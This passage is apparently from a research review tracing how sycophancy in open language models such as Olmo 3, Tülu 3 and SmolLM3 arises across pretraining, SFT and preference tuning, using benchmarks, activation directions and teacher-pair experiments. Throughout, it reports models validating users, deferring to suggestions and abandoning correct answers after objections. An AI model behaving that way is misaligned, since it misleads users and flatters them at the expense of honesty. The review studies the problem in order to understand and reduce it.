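Yang and colleagues tested this view by running the same three benchmarks on every main checkpoint of SmolLM3 3B, Olmo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B. SycEval uses factual questions. In half of its trials the user objects after the model answers, and in the other half a note giving a wrong answer comes before the question, so the score combines giving in to objections with deferring to the note. The Perez test, named after its first author, Ethan Perez, measures how often a model sides with the opinion in a user's biography, with 50% being neutral. The ELEPHANT score averages four rates, two for validation and one each for avoiding direct guidance and accepting a doubtful premise.

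In all nine comparisons (three models on three tests), the SFT checkpoint's score was at least 92% of the preference-tuned model's. Preference tuning raised the score in four cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, lowered it in four and left one unchanged. The average change across all nine was a rise of about 0.3 percentage points.

Three of the four increases were in Olmo 3. The table gives its scores in per cent, with some of the parts that make up each total:

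| Test of Olmo 3 7B | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual pushback (SycEval) | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Maths questions only | 76.8 | 46.9 | 53.5 | 60.6 |
| Medical questions only | 84.1 | 86.7 | 82.2 | 81.6 |
| Opinions (Perez) | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Political opinions only | 62.8 | 70.1 | 75.2 | 93.0 |
| Social sycophancy (ELEPHANT) | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
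| Validates people asking for advice | 47.1 | 83.9 | 89.5 | 88.7 |
| Validates posters whom the forum blamed | 19.6 | 74.0 | 87.6 | 82.4 |

The social test best supports the view. After SFT, Olmo 3 validated 83.9% of the people who asked for advice, while human replies to the same requests validated 19.3%. DPO added only 5.6 points to Olmo 3's rate. In the other two models, SFT also caused the largest rise in this kind of validation, and preference tuning then slightly reduced it.

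SmolLM3 seems to offer similar evidence on factual questions. It gave up correct answers in 24.5% of trials after mid-training, 53.4% after SFT and 48.0% after preference tuning. But the later checkpoints ran with reasoning switched off, while the mid-training checkpoint wrote out its reasoning, which may have helped it keep its answers.

The 92% figure understates the importance of the later stages because it also counts the agreement a neutral model would show. On the opinion test, Tülu 3 was 34.8 points above neutral after SFT and 42 points above after DPO, so by this measure SFT accounts for 83% of the preference-tuned model's bias. For Olmo 3, the SFT checkpoint had 68% of the final model's bias.

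Most of the remaining rise in Olmo 3 came during RLVR, which added 11.7 points, more than SFT and DPO together. The model that scores Olmo 3's general chat during this stage may give agreement higher scores. In Tülu 3, where RLVR covers only maths and precise instructions, the score rose by 1.5 points. If the scoring model caused Olmo 3's increase, then a kind of preference did cause it, even though it came after preference tuning. Yang and colleagues did not separate the effects of chat and checkable tasks.

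The averages also hide large changes in opposite directions. During DPO, Olmo 3 became 13.6 points more likely to validate posters whom the forum had blamed, but the share of replies that accepted those posters' framing of events fell from 87.7% to 70.5%. The overall score does not include the framing measure.

### Scoring the training data

Yang and colleagues also searched the training data for the source of sycophancy, using the models' internal activations. They took 450 questions from the opinion test and gave the model each one twice, once followed by the letter of the answer that agrees with the user and once by the other letter. The average difference between the activations at that letter gives a sycophancy direction:

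$$v=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[a(p_i,c_i^{+})-a(p_i,c_i^{-})\right]$$

Here $p_i$ is a question, $c_i^{+}$ the agreeing letter, $c_i^{-}$ the other letter, $a$ the activations at one layer and $N$ the number of questions. The agreeing answer was A in half the questions, so the direction should not simply represent a preference for A.

A difference between two sets of activations may not affect what a model does, so the team tested the direction by adding it to the final models' activations while the models answered 20 people who wanted approval for a bad idea or a mistaken belief. One person planned to propose during the vows at a best friend's wedding. A judge model rated the replies for sycophancy from 0 to 100. Adding the direction raised SmolLM3's average from 23 to 50 and Tülu 3's from 22 to 42, and the replies still made sense.

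In Olmo 3, the average rose only from 27 to 28. Subtracting the direction lowered it to 16, so the direction had some influence. Adding a direction from another layer raised the average to 35. Still, the check was weakest for the model in which preference tuning had raised all three scores.

The team then ran samples of each dataset through the final model and gave every example $x$ a score:

$$s(x)=(\bar a(x)-\mu)\cdot \hat v$$

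$\bar a(x)$ is the average activation over the assistant's words, or over the whole text for pretraining documents. $\mu$ is the average over all the training data in the sample, and $\hat v$ is the direction scaled to length 1. A positive score means that an example lies further along the direction than the average training example.

| | SmolLM3 3B | Olmo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | −0.069 | −0.077 | −0.034 (similar public text) |
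| Mid-training text | +0.020 | −0.021 | none |
| SFT answers | +0.025 | +0.052 | +0.014 |
| Preferred answers | +0.025 | +0.066 | +0.001 |
| Preferred minus rejected answers | +0.025 | +0.020 | +0.021 |
| SFT examples seen per preference pair | 43 | 17 | 7 |

SFT answers and preferred answers had similar scores, but the models were trained on far more SFT answers, partly because training went through the SFT data two to five times and the preference pairs only once. Yang and colleagues conclude that most exposure to sycophantic examples probably happens during SFT. They add that developers' choices of data would then be more to blame than users' preferences.

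In all three models, the four highest-scoring datasets came from SFT. The top two in Olmo 3 were persona datasets, which contain maths and coding problems written around invented people. They scored 0.168 and 0.164, while the highest-scoring preference dataset scored 0.070. High-scoring texts tended to include named people and words such as "glad" and "pleased", and low-scoring texts were drier.

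The direction apparently responds to more than sycophancy, perhaps including a friendly or conversational style. It is hard to see why persona data would teach a model to please. In a typical example, a beef farmer doubts a news report that cows have become 15% heavier and decides to weigh his own herd, and the answer explains how to calculate the change. In Tülu 3, CoCoNot had the fourth-highest score, although it is a dataset for teaching models when not to comply with a request.

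The Tülu 3 ranking also depends on which checkpoint does the scoring. The rankings from its base and final models correlated at only 0.18, compared with 0.91 for Olmo 3. These scores are therefore much weaker evidence than the benchmark results.

### A representation that forms early

A model may be able to represent sycophancy long before it has seen many example conversations. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) searched early checkpoints of Olmo 3 for directions representing four traits: evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor.

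A base model can't reliably follow an instruction to flatter someone, so the team had it continue stories about a man called Alex. One description gave him "an almost pathological compulsion to please those around him", and another made him honest. In one story, a friend asks Alex whether a business idea is brilliant. A judge model kept the continuations that made sense and showed the intended trait. The direction is the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of continuation.

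Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, or about 13 billion tokens. They may have formed earlier, but the method works only once a model can write coherent text. Directions from early checkpoints could also steer the finished assistant, although they changed considerably during pretraining. Results were broadly similar in Apertus 8B, whose first public checkpoint comes 1.4% of the way through pretraining.

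This shows that a model can learn the idea of a flatterer before post-training. It needs that idea to predict what a flatterer in a novel will say next, but it can have the idea without flattering its own users. The same method found a direction for evil equally early, yet the base model averaged only 1.6 out of 100 for evil without steering. Researchers therefore have to test separately for a habit, which is what the model does when the prompt doesn't call for the trait.

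An early representation also isn't evidence that the habit comes from SFT rather than preference tuning, because either stage could make a model use a direction that already exists. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that steering towards sycophancy had less effect after DPO, and they conclude that DPO suppresses the trait. But they measured how much steering raised sycophancy above the model's normal level. A model that was already more sycophantic could show the same decline because it would have less room to rise.

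### Where the example answers come from

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that other models, which had themselves been preference-tuned, wrote much of the SFT data. A small model that imitates GPT-4.1 may copy habits that GPT-4.1 learned from raters. Preference tuning at one company could then cause sycophancy in another developer's model, and someone comparing checkpoints would attribute it to SFT.

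The human replies on ELEPHANT make this more plausible. People validated fewer than a fifth of those who asked for advice, so ordinary human writing seems an unlikely source for a rate of 84%. Yang and colleagues also scored human-written Reddit replies on Olmo 3's direction. The replies averaged about −0.16, well below both the SFT answers and the pretraining text, though the researchers warn that part of the difference comes from human writing style. A better test, which they did not run, would be to train the same base model on answers written by people and see whether it became equally sycophantic.

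### Why volume may mislead

Counting examples assumes that each one has about the same influence, whichever training method uses it. But DPO trains a model on the contrast between two answers. In all three models, the preferred answers scored higher on the sycophancy direction than the rejected ones, by 0.020 to 0.025 on average. DPO could therefore make a model more sycophantic even when its preferred answers score no higher than the rest of the training data. This may have happened with Tülu 3, whose preferred answers averaged only 0.001 on the sycophancy direction but whose opinion score rose by 7.2 points during DPO.

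A smaller amount of later training can evidently have a large effect. If volume mattered most, pretraining would also outweigh SFT, but the models became highly sycophantic even though the trillions of tokens of pretraining text had the lowest scores of any stage.

Low scores may not show that preference data are harmless either. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) searched Olmo 3's preference data with an AI judge and a sycophancy direction of their own. The judge found sycophancy in less than 1% of the data, and more often in rejected answers than in preferred ones. Removing 30,000 pairs that activated the direction reduced the trained model's sycophancy only slightly. But DPO on the full data more than doubles Olmo 3's capitulation rate in the test by Blank and colleagues, so the judge and the direction missed most of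 whatever in the data causes this increase.

### Larger models

Yang and colleagues tested models with only 3 to 8 billion parameters. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 checkpoints from 30 lines of open models, some with as many as 70 billion parameters. They gave each model a short moral account, such as one by a person who put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. They wrote the model's first verdict themselves, "wrong" or "acceptable", so that every checkpoint started from the same answer. The user then disagreed, questioned the answer or made a neutral remark.

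The neutral remark is an important control because, at the end of its main pretraining stage, Olmo 3 7B dropped its verdict 46% of the time even when the user had not objected. Huang and Cai therefore counted only how much more often it did so when the user disagreed. The Yang team's test has no such control, so pressure may not have caused some of the changed answers it counts.

In most of the model lines, models already gave way to users before post-training. At the end of Olmo 3 7B's main pretraining stage, user disagreement made the model drop its verdict 24 percentage points more often. Within 2,000 steps of mid-training, which introduced instruction data, the effect had grown to 59 points. In Apertus 8B, it rose from 10 to 27 points during SFT. From base model to finished assistant, the effect typically changed by 11 points, rising in some lines and falling in others. So in larger open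 models too, the overall amount of sycophancy often comes from training before preference tuning.

Preference tuning had more influence on which questions a model gave in on. Huang and Cai tried to predict these questions for six finished assistants from their earlier checkpoints. They first used only a checkpoint's answers without pressure, then added its responses when the user disagreed. Adding those responses removed at most 15% of the remaining prediction error for base models, compared with 85 to 98% for DPO checkpoints.

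DPO checkpoints have an advantage because little training follows them. But in a similar comparison covering every kind of pressure, the figure for Olmo 3 Instruct 7B was 53% at the SFT checkpoint and 92% after DPO, so DPO must have changed the pattern considerably. Preference tuning can therefore change which questions a model gives way on while leaving its average score almost unchanged.

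## Whether base models already defer to users

If models learn to please users from raters, a base model should usually keep its own answer when a user suggests another, but if they learn it by imitation, a base model may already defer. Researchers have tested base models since 2022, and their results range from strong agreement with the user to almost none. The results differ partly because of the prompts and partly because of counting changed answers, since a model that changes its answer may be very open to suggestion or may have had low confidence in its first answer.

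### The early results

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Ethan Perez and others introduced the opinion test that Yang and colleagues later ran on open checkpoints. Perez's team ran it on Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. Larger models sided with the user more often, and large pretrained models did so even before RLHF, which changed this tendency little. Wei, Huang and colleagues describe the effect of RLHF differently in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023), first saying that it increased sycophancy and later that it failed to reduce it and sometimes increased it.

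Wei and colleagues gave the same questions to Google's PaLM base models. Agreement with the user rose by 19.8% between the models with 8 and 62 billion parameters, and by another 10% at 540 billion. When the team removed the user's biography, the models did not particularly favor the answers that matched it, so the biography must have caused the agreement.

It is less clear why size should matter. Wei and colleagues suggest that larger models may be better at working out which answer fits the user's opinion. If so, a small model can look independent because it failed to identify that answer.

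Instruction tuning, a form of SFT, raised agreement further at every size, by an average of 26% for the smallest model. When the user stated no opinion, all the tuned models except the smallest rejected nearly all of 2,500 absurd sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. But all of them tended to accept a sum when the user claimed to be a professor of mathematics who agreed with it. Instruction tuning involved no comparisons between answers, so these results support the view that a model can become sycophantic before preference tuning.

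By contrast, the blogger nostalgebraist found little or no sycophancy in OpenAI's base models when rerunning one of the Perez tests in 2023, as Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. Only OpenAI's later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with the user.

These results may all be correct. Questions of opinion have no right answer, so a base model only predicts what a second speaker would say. People agree with each other more on some websites than on others, so the prediction could depend on the mix of text in the corpus. Nobody outside the three companies can check this, because the corpora are not public.

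### How often base models drop a correct answer

Questions with correct answers give a clearer test. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, asked five pairs of base and tuned models multiple-choice questions with and without a misleading cue. They counted a flip when a model answered correctly without the cue but chose the cue's wrong answer with it. Four of the five base models had fewer than 5% as many flips as their tuned versions.

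Those figures compare counts, and a model can flip only on questions it first answered correctly. The base models had far fewer of these, so the table gives flip rates calculated from the team's counts. The counts leave out answers that moved to a third option, so the first column shows the minimum number of correct first answers.

| Model family | Base model: correct at first | Base: flipped | Tuned: flipped | Base: flipped, user's suggestion only | Tuned: flipped, user's suggestion only |
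|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3,173 | 0.3% | 46.9% | 0.5% | 33.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3,987 | 1.6% | 31.7% | 1.8% | 14.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 1,437 | 6.6% | 49.8% | 8.4% | 36.6% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 3,707 | 7.6% | 64.7% | 7.2% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10,248 | 54.4% | 23.6% | 25.4% | 13.2% |

The contrast is smaller for flip rates than for flip counts, but it remains large. Mistral's base model produced 1.7% as many flips as its tuned version, and its flip rate was 13% of the tuned rate. The last two columns are the most relevant to sycophancy because only one of the seven cues is a suggestion from the user. The others include misleading facts, worked examples with wrong answers and a fake earlier answer attributed to the model.

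Qwen2.5 is the exception, since its base model flipped more often than its tuned version. Gupta and colleagues point out that Qwen2.5's developers used earlier Qwen assistants to filter its pretraining data and write some of it. The base model may therefore already have learned from assistants, but the comparison can't test this.

The other base models may look more resistant than they are. For OLMo 2, the team also reports a flip rate of 5.3% among questions the base model first got right. This implies about 5,300 such questions. The model switched to the letter given in the cue on 280 of them and to a different letter on roughly 1,600. The base model also got fewer than half as many questions right as the tuned model, although the same two models scored 56% and 57% on MMLU in Yao and colleagues' experiments.

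The prompts are a likely reason. Gupta and colleagues gave the base and tuned versions of each model identical prompts, which controls for wording, but only the tuned versions had been trained to follow instructions of this kind. A base model that tended to pick the same letter whatever the question would get some answers right by chance and would seldom switch to the suggested answer. The published counts can't show how often this happened.

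The team also checked whether the base models registered the cues internally. They used a simple classifier to predict, from a base model's activations, which prompts would make the tuned version flip. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Across the four base models other than Qwen, the classifier averaged 0.70 when the prompt contained the user's suggestion and 0.54 when the team removed it. For the other cues, removing the cue barely changed the score. Base models therefore seem to represent a user's suggestion differently from other misleading cues, even when they don't follow it.

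Across OLMo 2's checkpoints, the flip rate rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after SFT, the largest change between any two stages. On this measure, the increase came from post-training, but most of it happened before preference tuning.

### Lead, push and flip

Yao and colleagues argue that a flip rate combines two separate quantities. The first is the model's lead, which measures how firmly it holds its own answer against the suggested one:

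$$\text{lead}=\log p(\text{own answer})-\log p(\text{suggested answer})$$

The second is the push, or how much of the lead the suggestion takes away:

$$\text{push}=\text{lead without the suggestion}-\text{lead with the suggestion}$$

The model can flip to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original lead.

Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 60% and a wrong alternative 20%. Its lead in log-odds is $\log(0.6/0.2)$, or 1.10. If the user suggests the alternative and this pushes the lead down by 1.5, the lead becomes −0.40. The model flips, because the wrong answer is now about 1.5 times as probable as the right one. Another model gives its answer 95% and the alternative 1%, for a lead of $\log(0.95/0.01)$, or 4.55. The same push leaves it with a lead of 3.05, so its own answer is still 21 times as probable as the alternative. Counting flips would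 make the first model look sycophantic and the second robust, although the suggestion shifted their log-odds equally.

Some push is reasonable, because a user's opinion can be evidence. Suppose a user picks the right option out of four 70% of the time and spreads their mistakes evenly over the other three. The user then names B 70% of the time when B is right and 10% of the time when A is right. A user's answer of "B" should therefore multiply the model's odds of B against A by 7, which is a push of $\log 7$, or 1.95. This push should be the same whatever odds the model gave B over A at first.

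The same reasoning gives a push of zero for someone who picks at random. For someone who is right only 10% of the time, it gives $\log(0.1/0.3)$, or −1.10, so the model should move away from that person's answer. A model that weighed claims as evidence would treat these three people very differently.

### How base models weigh a claim in the prompt

Yao and colleagues measured lead and push in 13 checkpoints from the OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used four sets of multiple-choice questions and 40 kinds of sentence that named an option. The speaker might be the user, a stranger or a professor of the subject, and might be hesitant or insistent. As a control, one sentence only mentioned an option, such as "One of the listed options is B."

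Every base model already ranked these sentences in much the same order as the tuned models built from it. The team picked ten comparisons, such as whether a professor's claim has more influence than a claim from a stranger who is nearly always wrong. Across the model families and question sets, base and final models agreed on the direction in 196 of 200 cases. The team concludes that models learn in pretraining to weigh a claim by its source.

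The base models gave some credit for expertise but hardly discounted an unreliable source. After a professor's statement or the user's own opinion, the odds of the named option were about 2.7 times what they were after a bare mention, a difference of about 1 unit of log-odds. A statement from a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time" had about the same effect as a bare mention. No sentence lowered any model's odds of choosing the option named in it, though a claim from such a stranger should.

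Much of the effect may have little to do with the speaker. Across all the models, merely mentioning an answer had between half and all of the effect of a professor's statement. Simply reading "B" makes the model more likely to write "B", and a test that compares a suggestion with no suggestion would count this as deference.

Credibility also doesn't fully explain the order. A user who insisted on an answer moved the models more than a professor who did the same. This lean towards the user was weaker in larger base models. In Llama 3.1, the user's advantage over the professor fell from 0.75 at 8 billion parameters to 0.13 at 70 billion. In Qwen2.5, the user had an advantage of 0.5 at 7 billion parameters, but the professor had the same advantage at 72 billion.

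After tuning, the professor's and the user's opinions had 2 to 4 units more influence than a bare mention in OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. In Llama 3.1, their influence stayed about the same as before tuning. Post-training can evidently make a user's opinion count for more, though it doesn't create the effect.

Leads grew much faster. Post-training multiplied the typical lead by 2 to 20, depending on the model and the questions, while accuracy on three of the four question sets changed by only a few points. The tuned models therefore flipped less often than their base versions when the suggestion came with the question, even though the suggestion pushed them at least as hard in most families. Counting only flips would make these models seem less sycophantic after post-training.

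### Giving up an answer in conversation

The results were different when the user objected after the model had answered. Yao and colleagues replied to correct answers with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", which offers neither a reason nor another answer. The base versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen mostly kept their answers, abandoning at most 20% at almost every level of firmness and close to none of those they held most firmly. The one exception on MMLU was Qwen, which abandoned its less firmly held answers more often.

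Every tuned checkpoint abandoned its answers more often than its base model did. On loosely held answers, the released models switched more than half the time, and Llama 3.1 Instruct almost always did. Even on the fifth of their answers they held most firmly, they switched between 6% and 52% of the time. The team concludes that models learn deference in pretraining and capitulation in post-training.

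Capitulation was already present after SFT. In Tülu 3, the SFT checkpoint capitulated most often and DPO reduced the rate. In OLMo 2, the rate rose through SFT, DPO and the final stage. In this pattern, SFT introduces the behaviour and preference tuning can raise or lower it. This fits Blank and colleagues' finding that DPO more than doubles capitulation in Olmo 3.

An objection that named another answer had more effect. When the user replied "I think the answer is B", the tuned models switched on 61% to 100% of questions, compared with 12% to 52% when the same sentence came with the question. OLMo 2 switched on all of its firmest answers. If the models were treating the reply as evidence, firmly held answers should have survived more often, as they did when the suggestion came with the question. Yao and colleagues therefore call this behaviour compliance. Qwen2.5 Instruct was an exception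 and switched on only about a quarter of its firmest answers.

Base models sometimes changed their answers after this kind of objection. Llama's base model changed about half of its answers regardless of its confidence in them, while Mistral's kept the ones it was most confident in. This helps reconcile the results with those of Huang and Cai, who found that most base models already give way in conversation. Their main measure used objections that state the opposite verdict, often against a first answer that the base model would not have chosen itself.

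Instruction data in late pretraining may explain more of the difference. When Olmo 3 7B's mid-training began to include such data, capitulation rose sharply, but deference to an opinion in the user's first message barely changed. This pattern is consistent with models learning deference from ordinary text and capitulation from example conversations, whichever training stage contains them.

Two other models in Huang and Cai's study complicate this explanation. K2-Horizon 3.7B deferred to users in conversation from its first available pretraining checkpoint. Apertus 8B stayed fairly firm until SFT, even though its pretraining mix included some instruction-style text. Instruction data may therefore need to make up a certain share of the mix, or be of a certain kind, to have this effect.

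### What tuning adds to the lead

De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, made a similar separation in 56 open models of 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. Each question had two options, the true answer and a plausible false one. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly without pressure and could also answer at least once in its own words. To cancel any preference for an answer letter, they presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

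In further tests, models changed their answers an average of 55% of the time when a claim came from an expert, 47% when it came from a very sure user and 17% when it came from a very unsure user. When the user mentioned being a professor but endorsed no answer, fewer than 1% of answers changed, so the models were responding to the suggested answer rather than to status alone.

On questions that both versions of a model got right, tuning lowered the flip rate from 23.3% to 16.3%. The typical lead of the true answer grew by 10.75 in log-odds, which multiplies its odds by about 47,000. The typical push also grew, by about 2.7. Because the tuned models' log-odds were more spread out, the team also measured both changes relative to each model's spread. By that measure, the lead still grew clearly, but the change in push was too small to distinguish from zero, so tuning mainly increased the lead.

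The benefit of tuning depended on model size. Tuning improved resistance to the most damaging kind of pressure in 17 of 23 pairs, and five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer. Among models below 7 billion parameters, tuning lowered the worst flip rate by a median of 9 points where it helped and raised it by 42 points where it hurt. Much of the evidence from open checkpoints comes from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, close to the size at which the effect changes direction. Tuning's effect on a small model may therefore be a poor guide to its effect on a leading assistant.

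These results also sharpen the conflict with Gupta and colleagues, whose tuned models flipped far more often than their base models. De Marez and colleagues and Yao and colleagues found the opposite when the suggestion came with the question. Lead and push can't explain Gupta and colleagues' result, since base models have smaller leads and should flip more easily under a similar push. The three teams also tested some of the same base models. The more likely cause is that Gupta and colleagues' prompts suited base models badly, while the other two teams used plain question-and-answer prompts that a base model can complete.

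### Why weak knowledge makes a model easier to sway

Distinguishing lead from push connects sycophancy to gaps in knowledge. Yao and colleagues sorted the questions each model had answered correctly into five groups by the size of its lead. Within a model, the push differed by at most a factor of two or three between the groups, while the lead grew several times over. The models therefore flipped mostly on questions they had only just got right.

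A user's push of 1.5 can overturn any answer less than about 4.5 times as probable as the alternative. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 30% to the right birthplace of a minor poet and 25% to a wrong one. The right answer's lead is only 0.18, so even a bare mention of the wrong town could change the model's answer. The lead for Dante's birthplace would probably be large enough to withstand an insistent user.

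Users should be able to mislead a model most easily on subjects it knows little about, such as rare facts, facts in languages that the corpus covers thinly, and events shortly before the cutoff date. They should also be able to mislead it when it has learned a fact but fails to recall it when asked. If so, better knowledge or recall would reduce some apparent sycophancy, even if the model were just as inclined to defer to users.

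None of these teams measured how often each fact appeared in the training data, so this link is still an inference. Researchers could test it with a fully open model by counting the training documents that state each fact and measuring lead and push. If the inference is right, the lead should rise with the number of documents while the push stays roughly constant.

The usual tests may underestimate the problem because they include only questions that the model first answers correctly. A user's false suggestion can also determine what the model says when it doesn't know the answer. People often ask chatbots about things they half remember, and the model may then repeat their guess more confidently than they stated it.

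Deferring is sometimes right, such as when a model has little idea of the answer and the user probably knows it. A large lead makes a model harder to sway from wrong answers as well as right ones. Post-training increased leads without a matching rise in accuracy, so part of the tuned models' resistance is overconfidence. De Marez and colleagues warn that methods for improving calibration could shrink these leads and make models easier to sway without changing their accuracy, so accuracy tests would miss the effect.

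### How the test format changes the result

Yao and colleagues ran every model in a plain format and in a chat template, which adds markers that show an assistant where each turn begins. When the suggestion came with the question, the template made little difference. It moved the typical lead of most base models by less than 0.5 and changed no push by more than 1.3. A shift of 1.3 could still change the model's answer to a question where its lead is only 1.10.

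Smaller changes in format affected which speaker a model gave more weight to. In the plain format, OLMo 2's base model gave more weight to the user than to the professor. When the team labelled the speakers "User" and "Assistant", the model gave more weight to the professor.

Base models are harder to test in conversation. In the chat template, OLMo 2's base model stopped answering with a letter after the first turn, so Yao and colleagues had to exclude it. Their evidence that base models resist a bare objection therefore comes from three models whose pretraining data is not public. Huang and Cai used plain speaker labels because Olmo 3's early checkpoints failed a comprehension check in the chat template. Because the two studies used different formats, their results may not be comparable.

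Some teams let the model write freely and have another model judge the reply. This is closer to ordinary use and can detect a polite partial concession that a single-letter answer would miss. But it also counts changes of answer that pressure didn't cause, such as those Huang and Cai saw after a neutral remark. Such changes may account for part of the high SycEval scores of base models. They may also account for a result by Genadi and others, cited by Yao and colleagues, in which small base models abandoned about half their answers after a bare challenge.

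Reading the probabilities of the answer letters requires no judge and lets researchers measure lead and push. In Yao and colleagues' checks, the most probable letter was almost always the one the model then wrote. However, a model that reasons before answering might reach a different conclusion, and none of the studies that used this method tested for that. The method also assumes that a base model treats the prompt as a request to choose a letter, and Gupta and colleagues' low counts of correct answers cast doubt on this assumption.

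To separate these explanations, researchers could test Olmo 3 7B at checkpoints from before and after instruction data entered its training, and then after SFT and DPO. Each checkpoint would first answer the same factual questions. The user would then make a neutral remark, object without giving a reason or suggest a wrong answer. The researchers would repeat this in the plain format, with speaker labels and in the chat template, recording the letter probabilities and a freely written reply each time. They would compare checkpoints only on questions where the first answer had a similar lead in probability over the alternatives. They would also subtract the changes that followed the neutral remark from those that followed the objection or the wrong answer.

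If the earliest checkpoint gave in to objections in every format, ordinary web text would be enough to teach a model to give in. If the effect appeared in every format only after training included instruction data, example conversations would be the more likely source. If it appeared in only one format, or only in the judged replies, the disagreement between the studies would mainly reflect differences in measurement.

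## What happens when the data of one stage are changed

Comparing checkpoints shows when a behavior appears but not which part of a training stage caused it. Several teams have therefore changed one part of a stage and measured the resulting model. They have changed preference pairs, fine-tuning examples, rewards and pretraining documents.

### How preference pairs pass on a teacher's habits

In Olmo 3 7B, capitulation rose from 12.5% after SFT to 31.6% after DPO, and was 33% after RLVR. Blank and colleagues searched the preference pairs for the cause and found no examples of a model giving in. Only 4% of the pairs contain more than one exchange. Using a keyword search and an AI judge, they narrowed these to 11 conversations in which the user corrects a fact. In all 11, both answers accept the correction and differ only in quality.

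Simple agreement doesn't explain the rise either. A judge model scored how far each answer endorsed the user's stance, and the preferred and rejected answers had almost the same average score. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed the user's belief, it was the preferred answer 87.3% of the time if the belief was true and 10.6% of the time if it was false. On the surface, these pairs train a model to agree with users who are right and to correct those who are wrong.

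Blank and colleagues trace the rise to the models that wrote the answers. In nearly half of the pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answer and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected one. In their test, the large model capitulates 13.6% of the time and the small one 0.6%. Because the large model's answer is always the preferred one in these pairs, DPO in effect trains the student to distinguish the two models' answers.

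Suppose someone sees two answers, one from the preferred teacher $C$ and one from the rejected teacher $R$, and has to bet on which is which. The odds that $C$ wrote $y_1$ and $R$ wrote $y_2$, rather than the other way round, are

$$\frac{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2)}{p_C(y_2)\,p_R(y_1)}$$

The Bradley-Terry formula gives exactly these odds if each answer's reward is

$$r(y)=\log\frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}$$

The reward that best fits the labels is therefore high for anything $C$ writes more often than $R$. That includes accurate facts and clear explanations, but also giving in to an objection. Qwen3-32B gives in about 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, so giving in has an implied reward of $\log 22.5$, or about 3.1, even though no pair shows it. The student would have to infer how the two models respond to objections from how they answer ordinary requests. The experiments don't show how a network does this.

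To test the idea, the team trained 15 more students from the same SFT checkpoint, using other pairs of teachers. The log-ratio of the teachers' capitulation rates explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates. In a straight-line fit to the published figures, each doubling of the ratio adds about 4.5 percentage points. The table shows some of the students, with their accuracy on MMLU as a check for side effects:

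| Preferred teacher (its rate) | Rejected teacher (its rate) | Student's capitulation | Student's MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, SFT checkpoint | None | 12.5% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 38.1% | 57.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | 0.6% | 39.3% |
| Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | 24.5% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | 6.6% | 53.7% |
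| OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | 17.9% | 55.2% |
| OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | 11.9% | 57.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B (24.2%) | Llama 3.1 8B (44.9%) | 5.1% | 53.8% |

Reversing the labels on the Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B answers reduced capitulation to 0.6%, but it also reduced the student's accuracy on MMLU to 39.3%. This was partly because the student had picked up the small model's wordy style, and 21% of its replies were cut off before naming an option. About half of the replies that did name one were right, compared with 57% at the SFT checkpoint. Preferring Llama 3.2 1B over Llama 3.1 8B also lowered capitulation, with a much smaller loss of accuracy. But nobody would normally train a model to write like the weaker of two teachers, and MMLU doesn't measure how much worse the model's ordinary answers became.

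The 76% figure depends heavily on Qwen3-0.6B, whose capitulation rate is close to zero. Among the ten pairs that don't include it, the log-ratio explains only about a fifth of the variation. Qwen3-14B capitulates slightly less than Qwen3-4B, yet training the student to prefer Qwen3-14B's answers nearly doubled the student's rate, and reversing the labels roughly halved it. The OLMo 2 teachers fit the theory better, because the smaller one capitulates more and training the student to prefer its answers raised the student's rate.

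Students may also be learning to do what the user says. Six of the 11 objections contain an order, such as "Try again" or "Correct yourself immediately", and a model that follows instructions more closely will change its answer more often. Larger teachers usually follow instructions better, which would explain the Qwen3-14B result. The test includes only questions that the model first answered correctly, so it doesn't measure whether the students also became more willing to accept valid corrections.

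The contrast between preferred and rejected answers contributes more to capitulation than the preferred answers do. Fine-tuning the SFT checkpoint on the preferred answers alone raised capitulation to 21.3%, an increase less than half as large as DPO's. Six other methods that learn from both kinds of answer each raised it to at least 32%.

The cleanest comparison is between two versions of Tülu 3's DPO stage. The official version used answers from many models, compared by an AI judge, and lowered capitulation from 11.4% to 7.0%. Blank and colleagues kept the prompts and SFT checkpoint but replaced the answers with new ones from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, and capitulation rose to 27%.

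### Why removing examples barely helps

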